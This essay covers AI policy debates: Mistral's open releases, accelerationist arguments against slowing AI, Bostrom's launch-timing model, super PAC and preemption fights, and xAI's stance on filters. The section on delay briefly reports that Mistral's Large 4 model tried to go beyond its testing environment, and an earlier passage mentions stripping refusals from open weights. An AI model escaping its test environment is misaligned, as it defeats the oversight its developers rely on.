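Mistral has not always published its best models. According to a summary of *Mistral Large*, the company kept the weights of its flagship Mistral Large private in February 2024. It did the same with Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025. It then released Mistral Large 3 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* says that openness helps developers and "puts AI in people’s hands". Large 4 is also open, but under a stricter licence that protects Mistral's income from hosting.

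Mistral does not seem to have explained publicly why it kept the earlier models closed. It probably did so for commercial reasons, since it sells access to its models. Safety more plausibly explains why it offers the specialised cybersecurity version of Large 4 only to selected partners, such as Orange Cyberdefense. By choosing who can use that version, Mistral accepts some responsibility for what people do with its models. But outsiders may be able to get some of the same capabilities by removing the refusals from the public version.

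### The missing safety framework

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Mistral was one of 16 companies that promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, but METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did not list Mistral among them in its review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Mistral does not appear to have published one since.

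Outsiders can compare Meta's releases with its written rules, even though Meta can change those rules. They can't judge Mistral's decision to publish Large 4 in the same way, because they don't know what test result would have led Mistral to withhold it. Mensch has dismissed American executives' warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence as self-serving. He could hold that view and still state how good at hacking a model would have to be before Mistral kept its weights private.

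## Why do effective accelerationists think that slowing AI is wrong?

Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Several readers asked what it was, and two months later Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) explained the thinking behind it in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. In 2023, Marc Andreessen brought similar ideas to a much larger audience with two essays published by his investment firm, a16z, *Why AI Will Save the World* and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). In the manifesto, he named both e/acc writers among his "patron saints". 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* noted that he had adopted the movement's language about a struggle between accelerationists and "decels".

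Effective accelerationists make four arguments against slowing AI. The first, drawn from physics, is that life and markets tend to capture more and more energy, and that people should help them do it. The economic argument is that markets correct mistakes better than planners do. The moral argument is that if AI is delayed, people will die whom it would have saved. The political argument is that any authority able to control AI could become a tyranny. Effective accelerationists often don't separate these arguments, but a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

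### The will of the universe

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter can rearrange itself to absorb more of the energy flowing through it, such as sunlight on Earth, and release it as heat. Beff Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe favours whatever does this well, including living things, intelligence, companies and capitalism. They regard capitalism as a form of intelligence that finds and uses resources. They want people to follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilisation grow and spread beyond the solar system. They think more intelligence would speed this up, so slowing AI works against it.

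England's theory is about how matter behaves when energy drives it, which is far from a theory of companies. Even if it did explain companies, it wouldn't follow that people ought to help. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the soil. Decay is as natural as growth, but that doesn't settle what the doctor should do.

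According to a critic in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, adherents say that anyone who fights the universe will lose. If that were true, nobody would need a movement to defend AI from people who want to slow it. If people can slow AI, accelerationists still have to explain why doing so would be wrong.

A better version of the argument leaves out the universe's will and rests on the claim that conscious, intelligent life is valuable, so more of it is better. A defender of the movement, commenting on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, attributes a similar view to Verdon, who reportedly thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. Many philosophers would find this reasonable. But this version no longer depends on physics, and anyone who values consciousness for its own sake has a reason to slow down if haste could destroy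 it.

### Markets and planners

Beff Jezos and bayeslord also think that nobody can steer AI well from the centre. They argue that officials work with crude models of a system that changes faster than they can follow. Information gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy, and if the people at the top are wrong or corrupt, everyone below them suffers. Competing companies, by contrast, try many things, and the bad ideas fail. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. They think rules that make every company behave alike leave less variation for competition to select from.

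Andreessen relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among buyers and sellers, and that no planner can collect it. Andreessen also cites William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 per cent of its economic value and the rest goes to everyone else.

This is a good argument against having officials decide in advance what people may use AI for, since no official could have listed everything people now do with chatbots. Competition also gives companies a reason to fix many faults, since a company whose assistant invents legal precedents will lose lawyers as customers. The commenter who defended Verdon thinks the main disagreement between accelerationists and their critics is whether markets alone will make AI do what people want.

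Markets do this best when the people harmed are the ones who can stop buying. If a model helps somebody release a pathogen, most of the victims will never have been its customers. Nordhaus's figure suggests that a developer's profits are a poor measure of how much a technology benefits everyone else, and its losses may also be a poor measure of the harm. Competition also requires survivors who can learn from a failure, as rivals can when a company goes bankrupt, and human extinction would leave none.

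Planners also make terrible mistakes, and Andreessen's main example is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the United States did not build them, which Andreessen blames on excessive caution. He also writes that the country could still build them whenever it likes, which makes the mistake easier to correct than the ones that worry AI safety writers. But nobody can bring back the people who died from coal smoke in the meantime, and Andreessen makes a similar point about AI.

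### What a year's delay costs

Andreessen writes in the manifesto that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder". He expects AI to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire.

Andreessen may be right that slowing AI leads to deaths, but "murder" is the wrong word for them. When a medicines regulator insists on trials, some patients die waiting, but untested drugs kill people too. Whether delaying AI is justified depends on how many people would die because of the delay and how much safer it would make AI.

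About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If AI would prevent all of these deaths, and delaying it by a year would delay this benefit by a year, the delay would lead to 60 million deaths. But it would also save lives if safety researchers used the time to make extinction less likely. Each percentage point they took off the risk would save 82 million people now alive, on average. The delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points, or about 0.07 if AI would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths.

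A reduction of 0.7 points is harder to achieve when the risk is small to begin with. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent needs the year's work to bring it down to 9.3 per cent, which seems possible. Someone who puts it at 1 per cent needs it to fall to 0.3 per cent, which is a lot to expect. At 0.5 per cent, even eliminating the risk would not justify a year's delay, unless AI would prevent fewer deaths than assumed.

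Andreessen thinks the risk is close to zero, so he sees no benefit in delay. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code, so it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a program can pursue an objective without being alive, as a chess program does when it tries to win. Mistral has said that its Large 4 model tried to go beyond its testing environment. This is very far from showing that a model would kill everyone, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has no goals.

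Andreessen also complains that people who warn of extinction offer no testable hypothesis. This is a fair criticism of some of them, but being unable to measure a risk doesn't make it zero, and the calculation still has to include an estimate of it.

The calculation also counts all deaths equally. That is reasonable if AI would end ageing, because an 85-year-old and a child would then lose the same long future by dying. If AI would only cure some diseases, the average person would lose many more years to extinction than the mostly old people who would die during a year's delay, so a smaller cut in risk would justify the delay. If clinical trials and factories hold up new treatments, a year's pause in building models might delay the treatments by less than a year.

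### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make extinction from AI a serious subject, works out the argument in more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He considers only people already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day.

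His first model allows two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent.

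It doesn't follow that people should accept a risk of 97 per cent. Bostrom notes that few would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once, even though the toss leaves their life expectancy unchanged. People can also wait while the technology becomes safer, and his second model finds the best time to stop waiting:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

Here *p* is the risk of extinction if the launch happened today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the answer is zero or less, the best time to launch is now.

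Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5 per cent, or one in 40, to match the 40 years that people have left. But only about 0.73 per cent of people actually die each year, because so many are young. The difference matters a good deal. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best wait if 2.5% die each year | Best wait if 0.73% die each year |
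|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none |
| 10% | 8 months | 11.7 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

Waiting is pointless when safety work achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough when it goes very fast, so the longest waits make sense when its pace is moderate. People now alive would die at a higher rate as they grew older, so the right wait in the 10 per cent row is somewhere between the two columns. It would probably still be several years, and a year's delay looks much less harmful than Bostrom's death rate implies.

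His later models account for people's preference for earlier benefits, their aversion to risking their lives, and changes in the speed of safety research. He expects this research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI (roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can), because they can then study the system itself. That burst might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of slower but still fast progress. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then being ready to pause before full deployment, perhaps for months or a few years. Accelerationists can cite his advice to reach AGI quickly, but the pause would be a deceleration, which Andreessen says will cost lives.

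Some writers on AI risk have criticized the paper. *Full speed ahead*, a post on Olle Häggström's newsletter, counts it as accelerationism and calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expects people to quote the surgery comparison as a vague case for speed, although the calculation assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. The critic also objects that ordinary people value things the calculation leaves out. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this way of counting as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a fuller view. He also writes in the paper that it supports no particular policy.

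Another problem with the surgery comparison is that a patient can refuse an operation, but a company that launches superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone, and people's interests differ. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier launch.

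### Counting people who don't exist yet

The result changes completely if the analysis includes future generations. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he planned to cover them too but left them out for length.

He had already done so more than twenty years earlier. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that the galaxies around our own could support so many people that every second of delay in settling them means losing more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that preventing extinction matters more than speed. Because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few years would lose only a tiny fraction of those lives, while extinction would lose all of them. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

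The effect is large even with much smaller numbers. Suppose that, if humanity survives, a thousand times as many people will live in future as are alive today. A year's delay would still lose at most 60 million lives, while extinction would lose about 8.2 trillion. The delay would save as many lives as it loses, in expectation, if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.0007 percentage points.

Beff Jezos and bayeslord want civilisation to fill the universe, but people who care about that above all have very little reason to mind a year's delay. Andreessen's argument that slowing AI will cause preventable deaths works best for people who care mainly about those alive now. Someone who holds both views has to say how much weight each gets, and even a little weight on the distant future makes safety more important than speed.

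The best reply is that a delay may never end. Bostrom lists a short moratorium that becomes a permanent ban among the ways a pause could go wrong. In 2003 he had counted any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential disaster, even if nobody died. Suppose a one-year pause cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point but has a 2 per cent chance of lasting for ever. If a permanent ban is about as bad as extinction, the pause can be expected to do more harm than good, even for someone who counts every future generation. Nobody knows how likely a pause is to become permanent, and it would depend a lot on who imposed it and how it was supposed to end.

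### Control and tyranny

Slowing AI everywhere would require an authority to decide who may train large models, inspect data centres and punish anyone who disobeyed. The founders of e/acc distrusted such authority from the start. In diyhpl.us' *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online conversation, Verdon recalls that he and his friends bonded over mocking AI safety and, more broadly, people who "seek to control our lives".

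Andreessen warns that companies could use AI regulation to keep out competitors. He compares this to America's ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they made money selling illegal drink. He thinks sincere AI safety campaigners are today's Baptists, and companies hoping for such rules are the bootleggers, who usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, he says, reformers wanted to break up the biggest banks, but the banks shaped the resulting law and are now much larger.

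The second reason is that they expect limits on what AI may say to keep growing. In his a16z essay, Andreessen concedes that every country bans some content and that almost every society forbids child pornography. But he thinks that once any system of restriction exists, governments and activists will inevitably demand more. He expects AI to become the "control layer for everything", so whoever decides what it may say would have more power than any censor of social media.

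Rules sometimes protect the companies they were meant to restrain, which is a good reason to ask who gains from a proposed law. But this doesn't show whether the danger is real, as Andreessen accepts when he says the arguments deserve consideration on their merits. "Inevitably" is also too strong, because countries have banned child pornography for decades and still differ enormously in what else they forbid.

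Bostrom shares some of the worry about tyranny. He thinks that enforcing a worldwide ban could lead towards a totalitarian system, and that a national pause that exempts the armed forces could shift AI development to more secretive groups. He is more favourable to a leading developer using up its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, which needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. The worry about tyranny is therefore a strong argument against a permanent worldwide ban, but it hardly applies to a company that delays its own model.

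The argument also leaves out the tyranny that could arise without a safety law if one government or company had far stronger AI than anyone else. Andreessen trusts markets to prevent monopolies. Zuckerberg dislikes central control as much as Andreessen does, but still worries that leading labs could gain dangerous power by keeping their best models to themselves.

### Should AI succeed humanity?

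Accelerationists disagree about who should live in the future they want to hasten. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* declares "no particular allegiance" to biological life. It describes parts of the movement, including Beff Jezos, as post-humanist, and argues that intelligence will have to move into machines to reach the stars. It compares the belief that humans must remain at the centre to the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

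Andreessen's manifesto, by contrast, describes markets and technology as a machine that works for people, who will always be its masters. He looks forward to a population of 50 billion or more. He doesn't explain how this fits with his admiration for two writers who are happy for machines to take over.

Others are somewhere in between. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, written by someone who found no reason not to call himself an e/acc, includes mind uploading, biotechnology and space travel among the movement's concerns. Uploading would mean copying a person's mind into a computer, so people might become the machines instead of being replaced by them. The commenter who defended Verdon calls it a smear to say that someone who accepts machine successors would accept an AI that kills everyone.

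A person can want the first without the second, if the change is gradual and people choose it. But Beff Jezos and bayeslord offer little protection against a worse outcome, a very capable civilisation with no conscious beings to enjoy it. They say we need not fear intelligent machines without consciousness, because conscious ones would outcompete them. Nobody knows whether consciousness gives a machine any advantage. If it doesn't, competition could produce such a civilisation.

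The disagreement also affects the argument about delay. A post-humanist might count a future in which conscious machines have replaced people as a success, but for the people whose deaths Andreessen wants to prevent, it would be no better than extinction.

### Defence first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded to Andreessen in the November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He agrees that technology has done enormous good and that people usually lose a lot when it is delayed, and he shares the fear of central control. But he thinks AI needs special care because it could become more intelligent than people and displace them. He also thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, since some technologies help attackers and others help defenders.

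Vitalik Buterin proposed speeding up defensive technologies first and called this "d/acc". The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. His examples include cleaner indoor air and better vaccines against pandemics, more secure software, and tools that help people judge what they read online. This partly avoids the trade-off between speed and safety, because better air filters and vaccines could make an engineered pandemic less deadly without postponing any cures.

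Buterin doesn't rule out slowing AI. In January 2025 he suggested making people legally liable for the harm their AI systems cause. If that weren't enough, he would consider a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need regular permission from several international bodies to keep running. The permission would cover all of the chips or none, so nobody could use it to favour an ally. He designed the system to address the fear of tyranny, but an accelerationist could reply that any institution able to switch off most of the world's AI computing is already too powerful.

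It is also hard to say which technologies are defensive. An air filter clearly is, but a model that finds security holes can help attackers as well as defenders, as the Firefox experiment showed. Markets will probably also supply too little defence. A company can charge millions of customers for a better model, but clean air in a railway station protects everyone who passes through, whether they pay or not. Governments or donors would therefore have to choose which defences to fund, and accelerationists don't trust planners to choose well.

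## Which safety measures do accelerationists fight, and which do they accept?

Accelerationists influence AI mainly through politics. Investors who share their views fund candidates, advise the White House and campaign against state laws, but no leading developer appears to have adopted effective accelerationism as company policy.

### Who acts on the view

Andreessen is the most powerful person to identify openly with the movement. Fortune (2023) reported that he posted "E/acc!" the day after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. He and Ben Horowitz founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has invested large sums in AI companies. According to Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), Bloomberg reported that White House officials and Republican advisers in Congress call the firm before they act on AI. A former official said that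 the firm's chief lobbyist could in practice veto proposed rules, which the White House denies.

Other writers use the label more loosely. *Failing the Future* (Leicht) applies it to an alliance of investors, officials and lobbyists who resist AI rules, whether or not they use it for themselves. David Sacks, an investor who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026, belongs to this wider group. In *Replay 2025* (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, 2026), he discussed "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try a new technology without asking first. Someone can hold that view without believing anything about the will of the universe, so Sacks's record is better evidence about the alliance than about e/acc itself.

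Among developers, OpenAI comes closest to having accelerationist ties, because its president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to the alliance's election campaigns. But OpenAI does not oppose all delay. It has endorsed an appeal for tools to slow AI development, and in summer 2026 it paused training on its most capable model for a little over two weeks. Zuckerberg argues against delay, but Meta's safety framework still provides for stopping work on a model.

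### California's SB 1047

The alliance's first big fight was over Senate Bill 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. It also covered versions of those models fine-tuned at a cost of more than $10 million.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage, and could not have released it if that risk was unreasonable. Developers would also have needed yearly outside audits from 2026 and had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who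 could have sued them for breaking the law.

a16z campaigned against the bill. It argued that the law should punish people who misuse AI instead of burdening those who build it, and that start-ups would lose the free models they depended on. Meta warned that developers would hesitate to publish weights if they had to answer for what strangers did with them. Wiener replied that people could already sue a negligent developer under ordinary law, and he amended the bill so that the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control.

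Meta and a16z both wanted to protect open models, but an exemption for open weights would probably have satisfied only Meta. a16z would still have objected to the state regulating how companies develop AI.

In August 2024, Musk wrote that California should probably pass SB 1047, since governments regulate other products that might endanger the public. He had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development the year before. So someone who regards filters as censorship can still want the state to regulate dangerous models.

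Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Casado (2024), in *a16z partner Martin Casado*, wrote that supporters of "common-sense AI regulation" were relieved. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. These objections were not accelerationist and, taken seriously, are an argument for regulating more models. A year later, Newsom signed Wiener's Senate Bill 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

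### Leading the Future

In July 2024, while Californian legislators were still debating the bill, Andreessen and Horowitz's *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) called bad government policy the biggest threat to technology start-ups. A year later, their firm and Brockman backed Leading the Future, a new super PAC. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.

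Piper (2026) reports in *The crypto playbook doesn't work for AI* that the founders of Leading the Future modelled the committee on Fairshake, which had spent heavily for the cryptocurrency industry. They planned to reward friendly candidates in both parties and make an example of hostile ones. The committee raised $125 million in 2025. HR NEWS reports in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each, and Brockman and his wife gave $25 million together.

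The committee's main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-sponsored the state's RAISE Act, a law on safety plans and incident reports for the most powerful models. Leicht thought this an odd choice because many people in the industry found Bores's proposals acceptable. The committee spent about $8 million to keep him out of Congress, while Public First, a rival group funded partly by Anthropic, spent $15 million supporting him. Piper wrote shortly before the vote that the attacks had helped Bores gain support, but he lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. Nobody can say how much the committee's spending contributed to his defeat, especially since Public First spent nearly twice as much.

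The November elections went worse for the committee than its totals suggest:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which listed two of Leading the Future's races as undecided. Many of the committee's winning candidates had safe seats and no record on AI, so their victories are weak evidence of what voters wanted or how the winners will vote. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The committee had spent more than $4 million on one of them, Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Brockman had pulled out of giving another $25 million in September.

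Public First helped to elect Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. The donors who kept another author of a state AI law out of Congress will now face both of them there. Democrats also won both houses, for many reasons besides AI. Leading the Future still intends to spend money in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

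### Overriding state laws

Leading the Future's strategist Zac Moffatt says the committee wants candidates who understand the need for "a national regulatory framework on AI", according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Congress can override state laws (known as preemption) and replace them with strict federal rules, weak ones or none. Accelerationists have moved between these options.

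Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December, Trump instead signed an executive order that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a critical survey of the firm's investments, Johnston (2026) credits the firm with having pushed for the order.

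In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a federal law. Under it, states could still enforce general laws that prohibit fraud or protect children and consumers, but could not regulate AI development or penalise a developer when somebody else used its product illegally. Sacks said the administration was responding to a "growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes", according to the Los Angeles Times article *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

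Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a more balanced deal that June. For three years, their draft would bar states from regulating how companies build AI. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans, disclose their risk assessments before releasing a model, and hire independent auditors every six months. A company that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

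Before Obernolte and Trahan published the draft, Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported that Leading the Future had supported Obernolte in his primary. The super PAC praised him as a proven leader on AI. Its support shows that it trusted him, but not that it accepted compulsory audits.

By December 2026 Congress had still not overridden the state laws. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, her later bill with Obernolte, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Such a law would give accelerationists a national standard, but not the relief from stricter states they had hoped for.

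The campaign is hard to reconcile with the movement's own philosophy. Beff Jezos and bayeslord want many competing experiments because they think central authorities make bad decisions. Fifty states with different laws look like experiments of this kind. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, defends state AI laws for a similar reason, calling the states "laboratories of democracy" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

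Accelerationists can answer that a developer cannot easily train a different model for each state, so the strictest large state ends up setting the rules for everyone. This is a reasonable argument for a single standard, but it doesn't establish how strict that standard should be. A moratorium on state laws without federal rules would also end the states' experiments with regulation without replacing them.

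### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dario Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called on the leading companies to slow down because safety work could not keep up with the models.

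Sacks, by then out of office, gave the alliance's clearest answer. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that if their unreleased models were really dangerous, they should slow down themselves, since they were the ones building frontier models, but he objected to their also asking for regulation. *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express quotes him as writing that demanding their preferred rules as a condition for slowing down "will look like blackmail".

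The challenge is fair, because a company that believes its next model could be catastrophic can stop training it without a law. According to Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving also thinks that a single laboratory should stop, because this would make it easier for others to do the same.

The employees said in their statement that they wanted the government's help because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If Anthropic paused, a less careful competitor might take the lead. Sacks suggested that the companies agree among themselves. Competition law could make such an agreement risky, so Amodei asked for an exemption, which only the government can give. Altman replied that companies could start on safety measures without one.

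Opponents also revived Andreessen's 2024 claim that Biden administration officials had told him AI would be a matter of two or three big companies working closely with the government, and that he should not fund AI start-ups. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) used this account to suggest that Amodei's proposal would lead to the same cartel. The account is one side's recollection of private meetings and does not establish what Amodei wants, but it helps explain why start-up investors see a request for safety rules as a threat to their business.

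Some people who value speed think a short delay is worthwhile if it prevents an accident that would lead to a much longer one. Rao (2026) summed up this reasoning in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* as "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". According to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement assured accelerationist followers that he, too, wanted to eliminate death and disease and would fight any permanent pause.

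### Licences, liability and tests

Accelerationists oppose licences for developing AI more consistently than almost any other safety measure. Andreessen suspects large companies of wanting protection from competitors, and licences would be a very direct way to get it. Even a fair licensing system costs a small company proportionately more than a large one, because both need lawyers and test reports.

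Computing-power thresholds exempt small developers, but that does not always win over investors in start-ups. a16z opposed SB 1047 even though hardly any start-up could have afforded to train a model that the bill covered. A threshold only determines who must obey a rule, so accelerationists who dislike the rule itself are unlikely to accept it because of the threshold. a16z also had an interest in the large models, because the companies it funds build products on them.

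Accelerationists oppose making developers liable for what other people do with a model. a16z fought such liability in California, and the White House included a ban on such state penalties in its framework. They object less to holding the wrongdoer responsible. Andreessen writes in *Why AI Will Save the World* that hacking, theft and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and that the police should enforce those laws. This approach works well against a fraudster who can be caught and punished, but badly against a mass killing, because a conviction does not undo the deaths and the killer may not have expected to survive.

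Accelerationists also oppose compulsory tests before release, as a16z's campaign against SB 1047 shows. The Trump administration had listened closely to accelerationists, but in May 2026 it considered requiring government clearance for some models, after Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears about cyberattacks. Sacks had left the White House by then. An economic adviser to the president compared the idea to the approval of new medicines, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

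Accelerationists accept voluntary testing much more readily. *America's AI Action Plan*, which Sacks co-wrote for the White House in July 2025, called for a federal centre to work with developers to evaluate their models for national security risks. The centre has since signed voluntary agreements to do so.

Accelerationists object less to transparency rules themselves than to who imposes them. Leading the Future spent millions against Bores, whose New York law consists largely of disclosure duties. But a16z's proposals for a federal AI law, published in December 2025, included a national transparency standard for models. That standard would be less demanding than New York's law, so the firm probably objects to how much developers must reveal as well as to which government requires it.

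Accelerationists fully support better cybersecurity. Andreessen wants governments and companies to use AI to find and repair weaknesses in computer systems, and to defend against biological attacks and terrorism. He presents this as the alternative to restricting models. Defenders would need more powerful AI to do this, so this kind of safety work is also a reason to develop AI faster.

### Compulsion, delay and engineering

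Accelerationists mostly fight measures that impose requirements on developers or delay them. They rarely object to efforts to make models more reliable. The *Action Plan* called for government investment in research on understanding and controlling AI systems. A company that sells an AI assistant needs it to follow instructions, so this work serves its customers and investors as well as the public.

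*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* doesn't fit this pattern neatly. Andreessen lists "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the ideas he considers enemies of progress, although companies do both voluntarily. "Trust and safety" is the smaller exception, because it usually refers to the departments that remove abusive posts from social media, and Andreessen mainly objects that they censor people. "Risk management" is harder to reconcile with the pattern, since it includes testing a model for faults before selling it. He may have meant only the kind that leads companies to give up on useful projects, but he doesn't say so.

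Sacks's answer to Amodei is a more interesting exception, because he was willing to let developers slow down as long as the government did not make them. Andreessen's argument about preventable deaths doesn't support that distinction, because delaying a cure leads to the same deaths whether Anthropic or Congress chose the delay. Accelerationists who accept voluntary pauses must therefore do so because they distrust governments, or because they expect a company to start again sooner than a regulator would let it.

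Leicht thinks that opposing almost every rule will hurt accelerationists. They have delayed legislation without proposing much themselves, so if an accident or an election makes Congress act, other people will have written the laws. He wants them to back moderate politicians and accept a law with some independent oversight now, to avoid more compulsion later.

Accelerationists' acceptance of safety engineering is also harder to maintain when that engineering causes delays. OpenAI paused training in 2026 because it needed better safeguards before it could continue. Those who want reliable models without delays have to hope that such pauses stay rare.

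## Why does xAI call safety filters censorship?

Elon Musk objects to safety filters partly because he thinks that AI could destroy humanity and that teaching chatbots to avoid giving offence makes this more likely. In April 2023, around the time xAI started developing Grok, he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was "training the AI to lie", according to Gizmodo Australia. He wanted to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" instead and thought this might be "the best path to safety", according to gHacks' *Elon Musk's latest project*. In the same interview, he called AI more dangerous than cars or rockets and said he was a "big fan" of regulating it, Fortune (2023) reported.

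### How avoiding offence could teach a model to lie

Developers use human ratings to train chatbots. Musk argues that if raters mark down true answers that might offend someone, the model learns to say things the evidence doesn't support, which he calls lying. He thinks a model trained to lie is dangerous and one trained to seek the truth is safe.

xAI gives one reason for this in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began a lawsuit against the state of Colorado. People increasingly use AI to find and check information, so whoever controls the leading models could quietly change what they believe. The company illustrates this with basketball. A developer from Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets could train a model to name Shai Gilgeous-Alexander as the best player instead of Denver's Nikola Jokić, and users wouldn't know why they got that answer.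 This is a good reason to care about a model's honesty, especially when the question is about a vaccine or an election.

Musk gave a different reason in 2023, saying that an AI that cares about understanding the universe is unlikely to wipe out humans because we are "an interesting part of the universe". This is much less convincing, since biologists find mice interesting and still dissect them. A very curious AI might want to experiment on people, or might decide that a few thousand were enough to study. An AI that wants to know the truth also might not tell it, just as a detective may lie to a suspect to find out what happened.

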